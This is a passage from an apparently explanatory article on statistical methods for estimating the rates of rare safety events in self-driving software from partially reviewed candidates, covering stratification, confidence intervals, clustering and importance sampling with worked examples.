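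The estimate is often zero early in a review. Suppose the true rate is 15 IPMM and Tier 1 has reviewed only 10% of the candidates, while Tiers 2 and 3 keep their sampling fractions of 50% and 80%. A true event then has a 4% chance of receiving a final verdict, so reviewers will have confirmed 1.2 events on average. Under a Poisson model, the chance that they have confirmed none is about 30%. Each confirmed event adds about 12.5 IPMM, so the estimate moves in steps from 0 to 12.5 to 25.

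The estimate is unbiased only if snapshots with no confirmed events are counted as zeros. In this example, the snapshots with at least one confirmed event average about 21 IPMM, so a team that waited for its first confirmed event before reporting a rate would overstate it by more than 40%. A zero estimate still needs an upper limit, as it does after a complete review. Chen and colleagues note that mature systems often produce estimates near zero, which can mislead when the uncertainty is large.

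YouTube has the same problem when it samples videos to estimate how many break its rules. For the rarer kinds of violation, a uniform sample more often than not contains no violating videos (Liu, *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, 2019).

### Strata and the order of review

So far every candidate at a tier has had the same chance of review. A company can instead divide the candidates into strata, for example by detector score or type of road, and sample each stratum at its own rate. It then applies the formula within each stratum $h$ and adds up the results:

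$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \hat\lambda_{hT}$$

The sum is unbiased because each part is. The company has to keep separate counts for each stratum at every tier.

Strata can also correct some of the bias that arises when reviewers don't take candidates in random order. Liu explains that YouTube wants to remove bad videos quickly, so it may send those with the highest classifier scores to reviewers first. The videos still missing a verdict then tend to have low scores. A self-driving company also has reason to review the most alarming candidates first, since they may reveal a fault that needs fixing.

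Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 candidates have high detector scores and contain 24 of the 30 true events, while the other 3,000 contain 6. At the time of the snapshot, Tier 1 has reviewed all 1,000 high-scoring candidates and a random 1,000 of the others, and the higher tiers have finished reviewing everything it escalated. They will have confirmed all 24 high-scoring events and about 2 of the 6 low-scoring ones.

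| Calculation | Estimated events | Rate (IPMM) |
|---|---|---|
| One pile, half reviewed: 26 × 2 | 52 | 26 |
| By stratum: 24 × 1 + 2 × 3 | 30 | 15 |

The single-pile estimate is too high by almost three quarters, even though Tier 1 has reviewed exactly 2,000 candidates, as in the running example. Liu's correction, post-stratification, likewise multiplies the share of bad videos among those reviewed in each score group by that group's known share of all videos.

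This works only if, among candidates with the same score, true and false ones are equally likely to have a verdict. Statisticians then call the missing verdicts "missing at random". *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) defines the terms for medical tests, where patients with a positive first test are more likely to get the definitive one. Verdicts are "missing completely at random" if their absence is unrelated to the first test or any other recorded trait, in which case there is no bias to correct. They are missing at random if their absence depends only on such recorded information, and "missing not at random" otherwise.

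Medical researchers often handle the middle case with the same kind of weights as Terres and colleagues. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes this for algorithms run on electronic health records, weighting each verified patient by one over the estimated chance of verification. The method also needs a correct model of that chance. A driving company would therefore need to record whatever reviewers use to choose their next candidate. If they pick from thumbnails as well as scores, strata based on scores alone will leave some bias.

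Every stratum also needs some reviews. If Tier 1 reviewers had worked down the list from the highest score and stopped partway, the lowest-scoring candidates would have no verdicts, and no weighting could make up for that. *Estimation of ascertainment bias and its effect on power in clinical trials* (Greene, Peduzzi and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in a trial to prevent serious falls. Patients who never sought medical attention for an injury left no medical records of it, so nobody could adjudicate those injuries and the researchers had to rely on the patients' own reports. A driving company can avoid the problem by reserving some review time for low-scoring candidates chosen at random.

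Finer strata make it more plausible that verdicts are missing at random within each stratum, but they leave fewer events in each. Liu suggests having enough positive and negative items in each stratum and cites the statistician William Cochran's advice to use no more than six or seven strata. Terres and colleagues use five in their simulations. With only 6 confirmed events, even five strata would leave most with one event or none. The overall estimate would still be unbiased, but the rate for any single stratum would be unreliable.

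### When true events take longer to decide

Stratifying by score doesn't help if the review delay depends on the verdict itself. In Liu's example, violating videos need extra steps to verify. Leaving out unfinished reviews then makes violations look rarer than they are, and Liu says the estimators cannot correct for this. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

In the running example, 6 of the 30 candidates at Tier 3 are still waiting for a verdict. The formula counts them as containing 1.5 true events, the same proportion as in the 24 that reviewers finished. That proportion may be wrong if reviewers set the 6 aside because they were hard. If all 6 are true, Tier 3 contains 12 true events and the rate is 24 IPMM. If none are, the rate is 12 IPMM. The company could settle this by having its experts review these 6 before it reports a rate.

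The 150 candidates waiting at Tier 2 are a bigger worry. Each true event among them adds 1 IPMM to the rate, and the formula gives an estimate of 7.5 true events. If Tier 2 reviewers tend to put off difficult cases and there are actually 20, the rate is 27.5 IPMM instead of 15.

Buchardt and colleagues discuss two ways round this. One comes from clinical trials in which a committee meets occasionally and decides all the pending cases at once. The delay then depends only on the date of the next meeting, so it is unrelated to the verdict. A driving company could do the same by having each higher tier clear its whole queue on a fixed day and calculating the rate straight afterwards.

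The other approach is to use only data older than the longest possible delay, so every case has its verdict. This removes the bias but discards the most recent data, and Buchardt and colleagues point out that it is especially bad for spotting trends. It would work better for a quarterly safety report than for an engineer who wants to know this week whether a fix has worked.

### When new candidates keep arriving

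The model assumes a fixed set of candidates, but new ones don't distort the estimate if they resemble the old ones. If another million miles adds 2,000 unreviewed candidates, $e_0$ rises to 6,000 and $m$ to 3, and the estimate is still 15 IPMM.

But suppose the new miles come from a different city, where the detector raises as many flags per mile but all of them are false. There are still 30 true events, now over 3 million miles, so the rate in the logs is 10 IPMM. The estimate stays at 15 because it applies the old city's pass rates to the new city's candidates. The estimate can also be wrong if the company adds the new miles to $m$ before the detector has searched them. It then falls from 15 to 10, regardless of what those miles contain.

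The simplest remedy is to set a cut-off date and leave later driving for the next estimate. The company could also treat each new batch of driving as its own stratum, but it would then need to review some of that batch before reporting a combined rate.

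## Confidence intervals from a handful of confirmed events

The estimate of 15 IPMM in the running example is based on 6 confirmed events. If reviewers had sampled different candidates, or the cars had driven a different 2 million miles of the same kind, the count might have been 3 or 10 and the estimate 7.5 or 25. A confidence interval has to account for both sources of chance variation. Terres and colleagues found an exact interval hard to derive because the model has many unknowns besides the event rate, such as each stratum's false-alarm rates, so they compare three approximations.

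### How much the estimate varies

Let $\pi$ be the overall chance that a true event gets through every tier by the time of the snapshot, which is 0.2 in the running example. If the number of true events is Poisson with mean $\theta m$, and each one independently has chance $\pi$ of getting through, the number confirmed is also Poisson, with mean $\theta m \pi$. A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, so dividing the count by $m\pi$ gives

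$$e_T \sim \text{Poisson}(\theta m \pi), \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{e_T}{m\hat\pi}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\theta}{m\pi}$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the product of the sampling fractions that the tiers achieved. In the running example, the variance is about 15/(2 × 0.2) = 37.5, so the standard deviation is 6.1 IPMM. All three intervals are based on this model.

### The Wald interval

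The Wald interval treats the estimate as normally distributed. With strata $h = 1, \dots, H$, it is

$$\hat\theta \pm z\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\hat\lambda_{hT}}{\hat\pi_h}}$$

where $z = 1.645$ for 90% confidence. The running example has one stratum, so the interval is 15 ± 1.645 × 6.1, or about 4.9 to 25.1 IPMM.

When the count is low by chance, the Wald interval understates both the rate and its uncertainty. Suppose the true rate is 15 but reviewers confirm only 2 events. The estimate is then 5 and the interval runs from −0.8 to 10.8, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes the true rate. With 6 confirmed events expected, the interval contains the true rate only 83% of the time. Its upper limit is too low in 15% of samples instead of the intended 5%, and underestimating the rate is the more dangerous mistake for a safety decision.

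Health surveys have the same problem with rare conditions. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) cites simulations in which 95% Wald intervals contained the true prevalence less than 85% of the time when that prevalence was below 2%.

### The parametric bootstrap

The parametric bootstrap replaces the normal curve with simulated reviews. It takes the estimated rates and sampling fractions as if they were the true ones, generates a new set of candidates, puts them through the tiers and calculates a new estimate $\hat\theta^{(b)}$. After many repetitions, the 90% interval is

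$$\left[\,q_{0.05}\big(\hat\theta^{(1)},\dots,\hat\theta^{(B)}\big),\; q_{0.95}\big(\hat\theta^{(1)},\dots,\hat\theta^{(B)}\big)\right]$$

where $q_{0.05}$ is the 5% quantile, the value that 5% of the estimates fall below.

In the running example, each repetition would draw about 3,400 candidates that Tier 1 would reject, 480 that Tier 2 would reject, 90 that Tier 3 would reject and 30 true events. It would then sample them at 50%, 50% and 80% for the three tiers. The number of confirmed events would be roughly Poisson with mean 6, with 5% and 95% quantiles of 2 and 10. Each event adds 2.5 IPMM, so the interval is about 5 to 25 IPMM.

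This interval can't go below zero, but it shares the Wald interval's main fault. If reviewers had confirmed only 2 events, the bootstrap would generate every repetition from a rate of 5 IPMM and hardly ever produce an estimate as high as 15 IPMM.

### The Gamma interval

The third method asks which true rates could plausibly have produced the observed count, as the exact Poisson interval does. Let $w_h = 1/(m\hat\pi_h)$ be the number of IPMM that one confirmed event in stratum $h$ adds. The estimate is then a weighted sum of counts that are approximately independent and Poisson:

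$$\hat\theta = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, e_{hT}$$

The interval comes from two gamma distributions:

| Limit | Quantile (90% interval) | Mean of the gamma distribution | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5% | $\hat\theta$ | $\sum_h w_h^2 e_{hT}$ |
| Upper | 95% | $\hat\theta + w_M$ | $\sum_h w_h^2 e_{hT} + w_M^2$ |

Here $w_M$ is the largest weight in any stratum. Like the exact interval, this one allows for one more event than was observed. That event's stratum is unknown, so the method assumes the one where it would raise the rate most.

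With a single stratum, the Gamma interval is the exact Poisson interval multiplied by the weight. For 6 events, the exact limits on the expected count are 2.61 and 11.84, and multiplying by the weight of 2.5 gives about 6.5 to 29.6 IPMM. If the true rate is 15 IPMM, intervals calculated this way contain it 94% of the time. Even a count of 2 events gives an upper limit of 15.7 IPMM, which is still above the true rate.

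In the stratified snapshot from the previous section, reviewers confirmed 24 high-scoring events that added 0.5 IPMM each and 2 low-scoring events that added 1.5 each. The variance for the lower limit is 24 × 0.25 + 2 × 2.25 = 10.5. The two low-scoring events contribute 4.5 of that because of their larger weights, although they are only 2 of the 26 events. The interval is about 10.1 to 22.8 IPMM.

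Michael Fay and Eric Feuer published the method in 1997 for age-adjusted death rates, which are weighted sums of the deaths in each age group. Nobody has proved that it always reaches the stated coverage when the weights differ, but it has in every published test. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, compared it with three variants that give narrower intervals. Only the original kept at least 95% coverage throughout their tests, which used simulated populations with an average of 10 or 20 deaths as well as data from US counties.

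These statisticians work at the US National Center for Health Statistics, which at the time suppressed or flagged any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths. They were considering lowering the threshold to 10, which would still exclude most of the event classes that matter most to Waymo.

### More review or more miles

In the variance formula, $m$ and $\pi$ appear only as a product, so doubling the miles at the same sampling fractions reduces the variance as much as doubling the chance that a true event gets through review. Either change would raise the expected number of confirmed events in the running example from 6 to 12. If the estimate stayed at 15, the Gamma interval would narrow to about 8.7 to 24.3.

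But $\pi$ cannot exceed 1. Once reviewers have checked every candidate, the variance is $\theta/m$, and only more miles can reduce it. If complete review of the 2 million miles confirmed 30 events, the exact interval would be about 10.8 to 20.3 events per million miles. Halving the standard deviation would take a total of 8 million miles.

Driving more miles also doesn't narrow the interval if the reviewers can't keep up. Suppose the company drives another 2 million miles and gets another 4,000 candidates, but Tier 1 still reviews only 2,000. This doubles the miles but halves $\pi$, so reviewers will still confirm about 6 events and the interval will be as wide as before.

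It matters a great deal which tier does the extra work. The table assumes that the estimate stays at 15 IPMM.

| Further review | Extra reviews (Tier 1, 2, 3) | $\pi$ | Expected confirmed events | Gamma interval (IPMM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 6 | 6.5 to 29.6 |
| Clear the Tier 3 queue | 0, 0, 6 | 25% | 7.5 | 7.3 to 27.6 |
| Clear the Tier 2 and 3 queues | 0, 150, 36 | 50% | 15 | 9.2 to 23.1 |
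| Complete the review | 2,000, 450, 96 | 100% | 30 | 10.8 to 20.3 |

Clearing the two higher queues takes 186 reviews, about 7% of the work of a complete review, and narrows the confidence interval about two-thirds as much. Expert time costs more, but probably not enough to change which reviews should come first.

### How the intervals performed in simulation

Terres and colleagues tested the three methods on simulated reviews with five strata and three tiers, running each setting 1,000 times. They raised Tier 1's sampling fraction from 10% to 100% to see how coverage would change as a review progressed. The target coverage for every interval was 90%.

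In the first simulation the events were common, with 58 expected per unit of driving. Early in the Tier 1 review, the bootstrap's coverage fell to 82% while the Gamma interval's reached 98%. The Wald interval's coverage was also somewhat above 90%. The bootstrap improved quickly as the review went on, and it gave the narrowest intervals.

"Common" here refers to how often the events happen in driving. With Tier 1 sampled at 10%, reviewers would still have confirmed only about 4 of them. The second simulation cut the expected number of true events from 58 to 11. At the lowest sampling fractions, coverage for the bootstrap and Wald intervals fell as low as 60%. The Gamma interval kept 97% coverage but was up to three times as wide as the bootstrap interval.

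Most of that collapse probably comes from repetitions in which reviewers confirmed no events. When 10% of candidates are reviewed, the settings imply fewer than one confirmed event on average, so about 40% of repetitions would have had none. Both the bootstrap and the Wald interval then run from zero to zero and are certain to miss the true rate. Chen and colleagues later let the share of candidates reviewed shrink almost to zero, and intervals from a closely related bootstrap missed the true rate nearly every time.

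The last simulation tested whether these results depended on the chosen settings by drawing event rates and sampling fractions at random for 100,000 scenarios. Only the Gamma interval was reliable in all of them, and it was the widest on average. Both limits of the bootstrap interval could be very unreliable, whereas only the upper limit of the Wald interval was unreliable.

The simulated detectors were much more precise than the one in the running example. About 21% of candidates were true events in the common case and 5% in the rare one, against 0.75%. This affects the results because the variance formula treats $\pi$ as known, while the estimator uses the fractions that the tiers actually achieved, which cancels some of the sampling noise. With a single tier, the true variance is approximately

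$$\frac{\theta}{m\pi}\,\big[1 - q(1-\pi)\big]$$

where $q$ is the share of candidates that are true events. In one stratum of the common-event simulation $q$ was about a half, so at 10% review a single tier would have a variance 46% below the formula's. That probably explains some of the excess coverage of the Wald and Gamma intervals. In the running example the correction only lowers the standard deviation from 6.1 to 5.9 IPMM, so a company with a very imprecise detector should expect less of a safety margin than the simulations suggest.

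### The case for the widest interval

Terres and colleagues recommend the Gamma interval when events are rare, when their frequency isn't known in advance, or when Waymo has to report rates at every stage of review. Their main reason is that the company uses these rates to decide whether to put software on public roads, and an interval that is too narrow could make a dangerous version look acceptable. They add that the Gamma interval errs about equally often in each direction, so it won't systematically make the software look better or worse than it is.

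They would allow the Wald interval for common events if the company requires a minimum amount of review before anyone reports a rate. They warn that bootstrap intervals can fall drastically short of their nominal coverage when the sampling fraction is low, for example below 25%. In the running example, a true event has only a 20% chance of getting through review.

A wide interval may be inconclusive. If the company needed to show a rate below 27 IPMM, the software would pass with the Wald interval but not with the Gamma interval. Terres and colleagues concede that excessive width limits the Gamma interval's usefulness in many settings. Talih and colleagues likewise found it often too wide for death rates.

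For safety events, the conservative choice still seems right, because a company can usually narrow the interval by doing more review. In the running example, clearing the two higher queues would lower the upper limit to about 23 if the estimate held. The argument is weaker for quirks such as needless slowing, where an overly wide interval might hide a real improvement and an overly narrow one would do little harm.

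### When reviewers confirm nothing

If Tier 3 had reviewed its 24 candidates and rejected them all, the Gamma interval would run from zero to about three times the weight, or 7.5 IPMM. This is the rule of three applied to the 0.4 million miles that the review effectively covered (20% of 2 million).

The formula fails if nothing reaches Tier 3. If Tier 2 had rejected all 150 of its candidates, for example, Tier 3's sampling fraction would have been 0/0 and the weight would have been undefined. Terres and colleagues set the estimate to zero in this case but do not say which weight the interval should use. That choice could have affected the Gamma interval's coverage in their rare-event simulation, where many reviews would have ended with nothing confirmed.

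The solution is simple with a single stratum. A true event had a 25% chance of getting past Tier 2 and none did, so Tier 3's sampling fraction is irrelevant. The upper limit is 3/(2 × 0.25) = 6 IPMM. Including Tier 3's planned 80% fraction would raise the limit to 7.5 IPMM, which is safe but higher than necessary.

With several strata, the gap matters even when some of them have confirmed events, because the upper limit depends on the largest weight. The stratum where the process stopped early may well have the least review and therefore the largest weight, and leaving it out would then make the limit too low. The company can avoid this by setting review probabilities in advance, as Chen and colleagues do, because every candidate then has a weight whether or not anyone confirms it.

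### Checking the interval more than once

A 90% confidence interval has its stated coverage for one planned look at the data, but a streaming process makes it easy to look many times. Suppose the true rate is exactly 15 IPMM and managers will approve the software as soon as the upper limit drops below 15. With one planned look, the chance of approving it is at most 5%. If they look when roughly 10%, 16%, 21%, 26% and 31% of true events would have had a final verdict, the chance that at least one look leads to approval is about 12%, and it keeps growing with further looks.

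A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval at every look, with at most a 10% chance (for 90% confidence) that any interval misses the true value. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) suggests reporting them at the interim analyses of medical trials. Lindon and Kallus (2024) derive one for Poisson events, such as crash reports from users of new software, in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*.

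Their method tests every possible value $L$ of the expected number of events so far. If $n$ events have occurred, the simplest version calculates

$$M(n, L) = \int_0^\infty u^n e^{-(u-1)L}\; e^{-u}\,du = \frac{n!\;e^L}{(1+L)^{n+1}}$$

Here $u^n e^{-(u-1)L}$ is how many times more probable the count would be if the expected number were $uL$ instead of $L$, and $e^{-u}$ is the weight given to each $u$. $M$ therefore measures how much better the data fit a weighted average of alternative rates than they fit $L$. If $L$ is correct at every moment, the chance that $M$ ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, so the 90% interval consists of all $L$ for which $M$ is at most 10.

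With $n = 6$, the formula becomes $720\,e^L/(1+L)^7$, which is at or below 10 when $L$ is between about 1.18 and 15.2. Dividing by $m\pi = 0.4$ gives an interval of about 3 to 38 IPMM. This interval is roughly one and a half times as wide as the Gamma interval, but it remains valid even if managers check it every hour and stop whenever they like.

The guarantee also holds for tiered review if true events receive their verdicts in random order and the company knows the sampling fractions. Terres and colleagues estimate those fractions from the counts, so the interval of 3 to 38 is approximate. The interval also doesn't account for reviewers putting off hard cases.

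Engineers often care less about the rate itself than about whether a new version is worse than the old one. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides sequential tests for comparing counts, such as the errors from two software versions when a company tries the new one on a few users first. A confidence sequence would suit daily monitoring, with the narrower Gamma interval reserved for a launch decision at a point fixed in advance.

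### When one fault causes several events

All these intervals assume independent Poisson events. An example in ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, makes the same assumption. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses that example.

A software fault can cause many events without violating this assumption. If a car misreads an unusual sign about once in every 100,000 miles, at unrelated times and places, the fault raises $\theta$ but the counts can still be Poisson. The assumption fails when one situation triggers the fault repeatedly. A badly marked freeway closure could trigger the fault in every robotaxi that passes it that night, and a company that simulates the same log several times could count one mistake each time.

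Kegler (2007), in *Applying the compound Poisson process model*, deals with this problem in US data on violent deaths, where one incident can have several victims. The model treats incidents as Poisson and lets each have any number of deaths. If incident $k$ has $C_k$ deaths, the estimated variance of the total is $\sum C_k^2$ instead of $\sum C_k$. In one example, 19 incidents had one young victim each and 6 had two, and the correction made the interval 19% wider. In simulations where 30% of incidents had more than one death, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true rate only about 86% of the time, while corrected intervals stayed close to 95%.

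Partial review changes the picture, because reviewers may confirm one event from a cluster and never see the rest. If every cluster contains $c$ events and each is sampled independently, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\theta}{m}\left(\frac{1}{\pi} + c - 1\right)$$

More review reduces only the first term in the brackets. Suppose the events in the running example come in fives, as when one stopped robotaxi traps four others behind it. This clustering raises the standard deviation from 6.1 to 8.2 IPMM. Completing the review would then reduce it only to 6.1, compared with 2.7 if the events were independent. More miles would therefore help more than more review, contrary to the simple formula.

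If the company can tell which events belong together, it can treat each cluster as one event whose weight is the sum of the weights in the cluster. If 2 of the 6 confirmed events came from the same jam, four events would add 2.5 IPMM each and one would add 5, and the Gamma interval would widen from 6.5–29.6 to about 5.5–36. The company could also report the rate of jams instead of the rate of trapped cars, which makes independence more plausible but measures a different quantity.

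Some clusters are harder to recognise, such as events scattered over a week of unusual roadworks. Kegler found that even the corrected interval is sensitive to this kind of variation in the number of incidents. Zheng et al. (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, allow for extra variation in the monthly disengagement counts of four companies testing in California. They measure how much more the counts vary than a Poisson model predicts and multiply the standard errors by the square root of that factor. Six confirmed events are far too few to estimate such a factor, so the company would have to estimate it from a more common type of event and assume the rare ones cluster to the same degree.

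## Choosing which driving to simulate and which events to review

More than 99% of the 4,000 candidates in the running example are false alarms, so reviewers who take them in random order spend nearly all their time on rejections. Waymo uses importance sampling to make better use of the same hours. It predicts where events are likely with machine-learning models, samples there more often, and weights the results to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

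### Simulating old logs with new software

Chen and colleagues describe a process with three steps:

1. Draw run segments from the logs, favouring interesting ones, such as busy roads with other road users close to the car.
2. Simulate each chosen segment with the new software driving, and flag candidate events automatically.
3. Draw a sample of the candidates, favouring those likely to be real, and send them to human reviewers.

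The logs may cover tens of millions of miles, collected over several years and software versions. Waymo simulates tens of thousands to millions of these miles. The case study in the 2026 paper involved millions of simulations but only tens of thousands of human reviews.

The situations in old logs, such as a light turning yellow as the car approaches, are as useful for testing a new version of the software as for testing the old one, and they are available immediately. The events in those logs are the old version's mistakes, so counting them would reveal little about the new one. The company can also rerun a situation with small changes. For example, if the car's speed is slightly different when the light turns yellow, an easy decision about whether to stop can become a difficult one. The resulting rate is for simulated driving and applies to the road only as far as the simulator is realistic.

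The exposure is still all $m$ million logged miles, not just the simulated ones. Dividing by the simulated miles alone would overestimate the rate, because the company deliberately chose busier miles to simulate.

### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

Let $s_i$ be the chance that the company simulates segment $i$, and $h_i$ the chance that it then sends the resulting candidate to a reviewer. The overall chance is $p_i = s_i h_i$, and each confirmed event counts as $1/p_i$ events:

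$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{confirmed } i} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator weights each confirmed event by the inverse of its overall chance of being simulated and reviewed. Suppose the company gives a segment at a busy junction a 40% chance of simulation, and gives a candidate event found there a 50% chance of review. The overall chance is 20%, so a confirmed event there has a weight of 5. On a quiet freeway the chances might be 2% and 25%, for a weight of 200. With 2 million logged miles, the junction event adds 2.5 IPMM to the estimate and the freeway event adds 100.

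The estimate is unbiased because each true event in the logs contributes $1/p_i$ if it is reviewed, which happens with probability $p_i$, and 0 otherwise, for an average of exactly 1. This holds however bad the machine-learning models are, provided that every true event has some chance of review and the company records that chance. A bad model does make the estimate noisier.

The tier estimator works the same way, since the weight of 5 in the running example is one divided by the product of the three sampling fractions. If the company had also sampled which segments to simulate, it would multiply that product by the segment's chance of being selected.

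Waymo uses a separate random draw to decide whether to include each segment and each candidate. This scheme, called Poisson sampling, lets many computers make the decisions in parallel without keeping a shared tally, but the number of reviews varies a little from one sample to the next.

### The square-root rule

Reviewers have time for $n$ candidates, and a model gives each candidate $i$ a probability $r_i$ of being real. The company has to decide how to spread the reviews.

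A candidate adds $1/p_i$ to the estimated number of events if it is real and gets reviewed, which happens with probability $r_i p_i$. Under the Poisson model its contribution to the variance is that probability times the square of the weight, $r_i p_i \times 1/p_i^2 = r_i/p_i$. The total is

$$V = \sum_i \frac{r_i}{p_i}, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i p_i = n$$

Raising $p_i$ slightly reduces $V$ at a rate of $r_i/p_i^2$. If that rate were higher for one candidate than for another, the company could lower the variance by shifting some chance of review from one to the other. So at the best allocation the rate is the same for every candidate, which means

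$$\frac{r_i}{p_i^2} = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_i \propto \sqrt{r_i}$$

Liu derives a rule for sampling YouTube videos under which a candidate that is 100 times as likely to be real should get only 10 times the chance of review.

Suppose the company has simulated every segment and a model gives 100 of the 4,000 candidates high scores. Of the 30 true events, 20 are among these 100 and 10 are among the 3,900 low-scoring candidates. A single tier of experts can review 400 candidates. A high-scoring candidate has a 0.2 probability of being real, and a low-scoring one has a probability of about 0.0026. The chance of review should be proportional to the square roots of these probabilities, 0.447 and 0.051, so a high-scoring candidate should be about nine times as likely to be reviewed.

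| Sampling | Reviews (high, low) | Weight (high, low) | Expected confirmed events | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10, 390 | 10, 10 | 3 | 300 |
| Square-root rule | 74, 326 | 1.4, 12 | 15.6 | 147 |
| All high scores, then a random 300 | 100, 300 | 1, 13 | 20.8 | 150 |

The rule cuts the standard deviation from 8.7 to 6.1 IPMM. Uniform sampling would need about 820 reviews to do as well. The 10 low-scoring events are only a third of the total but contribute most of the remaining variance, about 120 of the 147.

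The company doesn't need to follow the rule exactly. The last row shows that reviewing every high-scoring candidate is nearly as precise, and it is simpler to organise.

If the company knows how many candidates are in each stratum and estimates each stratum separately, the chance of review should instead be proportional to $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$. This rule is called Neyman allocation, and Terres and colleagues mention it as an option for tiered review. The chance of review is highest at $r = 0.5$, because strata where nearly all candidates are real or nearly all are false need less checking. For rare events, $1-r$ is close to 1, so the two rules give almost the same allocation.

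### Greedy and defensive sampling

Chen and colleagues describe a range of sampling schemes with one exponent, $p_i \propto r_i^{\gamma}$. Uniform sampling has $\gamma = 0$, the square-root rule has $\gamma = 0.5$, and sampling in proportion to the chance that an event is real has $\gamma = 1$. They call sampling defensive when $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and greedy when it is above.

It is tempting to be greedy, since reviewers then confirm more events. But putting the exponent into the variance formula gives

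$$V = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i r_i^{\gamma}\Big)\Big(\sum_i r_i^{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

as long as no candidate's chance of review reaches 100%. Swapping $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$ leaves the result unchanged, so directly proportional sampling is no more precise than uniform sampling. The table shows this for the same 4,000 candidates with only 100 reviews.

| Sampling | $\gamma$ | Chance of review (high, low) | Expected confirmed events | Variance |
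|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 0.75 | 1,200 |
| Square-root rule | 0.5 | 18.5%, 2.1% | 3.9 | 587 |
| Proportional | 1 | 66.7%, 0.85% | 13.4 | 1,200 |

Proportional sampling finds 18 times as many events as uniform sampling but does not estimate the rate any more accurately. In about 92% of samples, it finds none of the low-scoring events, and the estimate is around 10 IPMM instead of 15. In the rest, a single low-scoring event with a weight of 117 pushes the estimate up to nearly 70. The low estimate looks well supported because it rests on 13 confirmed events.

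Something similar happened in Waymo's case study, where Chen and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to historical data and got 0.9. Reviewers confirmed 38 events in one category, with weights from 1 to 20 that added up to 231. They confirmed one event in another category, and its weight was 385. More than half of the combined estimate therefore came from a single event. (Weights as uneven as this also call for different confidence intervals.)

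Sampling in two steps can favor high scores more strongly than intended, because the exponents add up. If one team chooses segments by the square-root rule and another chooses candidates by the same rule with equivalent scores, the overall chance of selection is proportional to $r$ itself, and the gain over uniform sampling disappears. Chen and colleagues used an exponent of 0.25 at each step of their two-step simulation to get 0.5 overall. In practice, the second score should be better informed because it can use the simulation result, but the company still needs to check the product of the two chances.

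Sampling can give arbitrarily bad estimates if some true events have almost no chance of review. Owen (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an infinite variance.

### Keeping some of the reviews random

The standard protection is to spend part of the budget on a uniform sample. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed mixing a share $\lambda$ of ordinary sampling into the targeted kind. For $n$ reviews of $N$ candidates, with $g_i$ as the chance that the targeted scheme would have given candidate $i$,

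$$p_i = \lambda\,\frac{n}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,g_i \;\ge\; \lambda\,\frac{n}{N}$$

Each weight and the variance are then at most $1/\lambda$ times what they would be under uniform sampling, however wrong the scores are. Hesterberg generally used a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for harder problems, and found that the exact choice mattered little as long as it wasn't close to zero.

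In the example with 100 reviews, suppose the company splits them evenly between uniform and proportional sampling. The variance falls from 1,200 under either scheme alone to 654. That is close to the square-root rule's 587, and reviewers would confirm about 7 events instead of 4. A company that wants to find failures as well as count them might reasonably prefer this mixture.

The random share also helps when one set of reviews has to serve several purposes. Hesterberg drew samples of 40 from a standard normal distribution to estimate the probability of an extreme value (1%) and the mean. Compared with ordinary sampling, sampling aimed at the extreme values divided the squared error of the probability estimate by about 36 but multiplied that of the mean by about 650. With 10% ordinary sampling mixed in, the squared error of the probability estimate was still divided by about 33, and that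 of the mean was multiplied by only about 4. A company has the same problem if it picks candidates for review because they show signs of a traffic jam and then uses the verdicts to estimate how often the car brakes needlessly.

Robotics researchers use the same technique. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) evaluates a robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so uniform testing would take about 2,800 runs to produce one failure. The paper targets risky starting situations but includes enough ordinary ones to give every situation some chance of selection.

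### When the scores are wrong or out of date

The square-root rule requires true probabilities, and a classifier's scores usually differ from them. Liu explains that engineers often add extra positive examples to the training data because the classifier would otherwise have too few to learn from. A score of 0.2 may then correspond to a true chance of 0.002. Engineers can correct the scores by using past reviews to estimate what share of the candidates at each score were real, either by fitting a smooth curve or by grouping the scores into a few buckets.

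With buckets, an estimate can get stuck at zero. If past reviews found no events in the lowest bucket, which is common when events are rare, its estimated probability is zero and the rule assigns it no reviews, so nobody finds the events that would correct the estimate. A smooth curve avoids this by extending the pattern from higher scores. Choosing a share of the reviews at random also avoids it.

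Past reviews also go out of date. On YouTube, people who upload banned videos may learn to evade the classifier. In driving, much of the change comes from the company's own software updates, each of which fixes some faults and may introduce others in situations the old version handled well. Chen and colleagues found an irregular bump in the distribution of sampling probabilities in their case study and attributed it to differences between the models' training data and the data under test.

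A moderate change does limited harm. Suppose the company reviews 400 candidates by the square-root rule, but with the new version the high-scoring group contains only 10 true events and the low-scoring group contains 20. The estimate is still unbiased, and its variance is 253, compared with 300 for uniform sampling. If 25 of the 30 events had low scores, the variance would be 306, slightly worse than uniform sampling.

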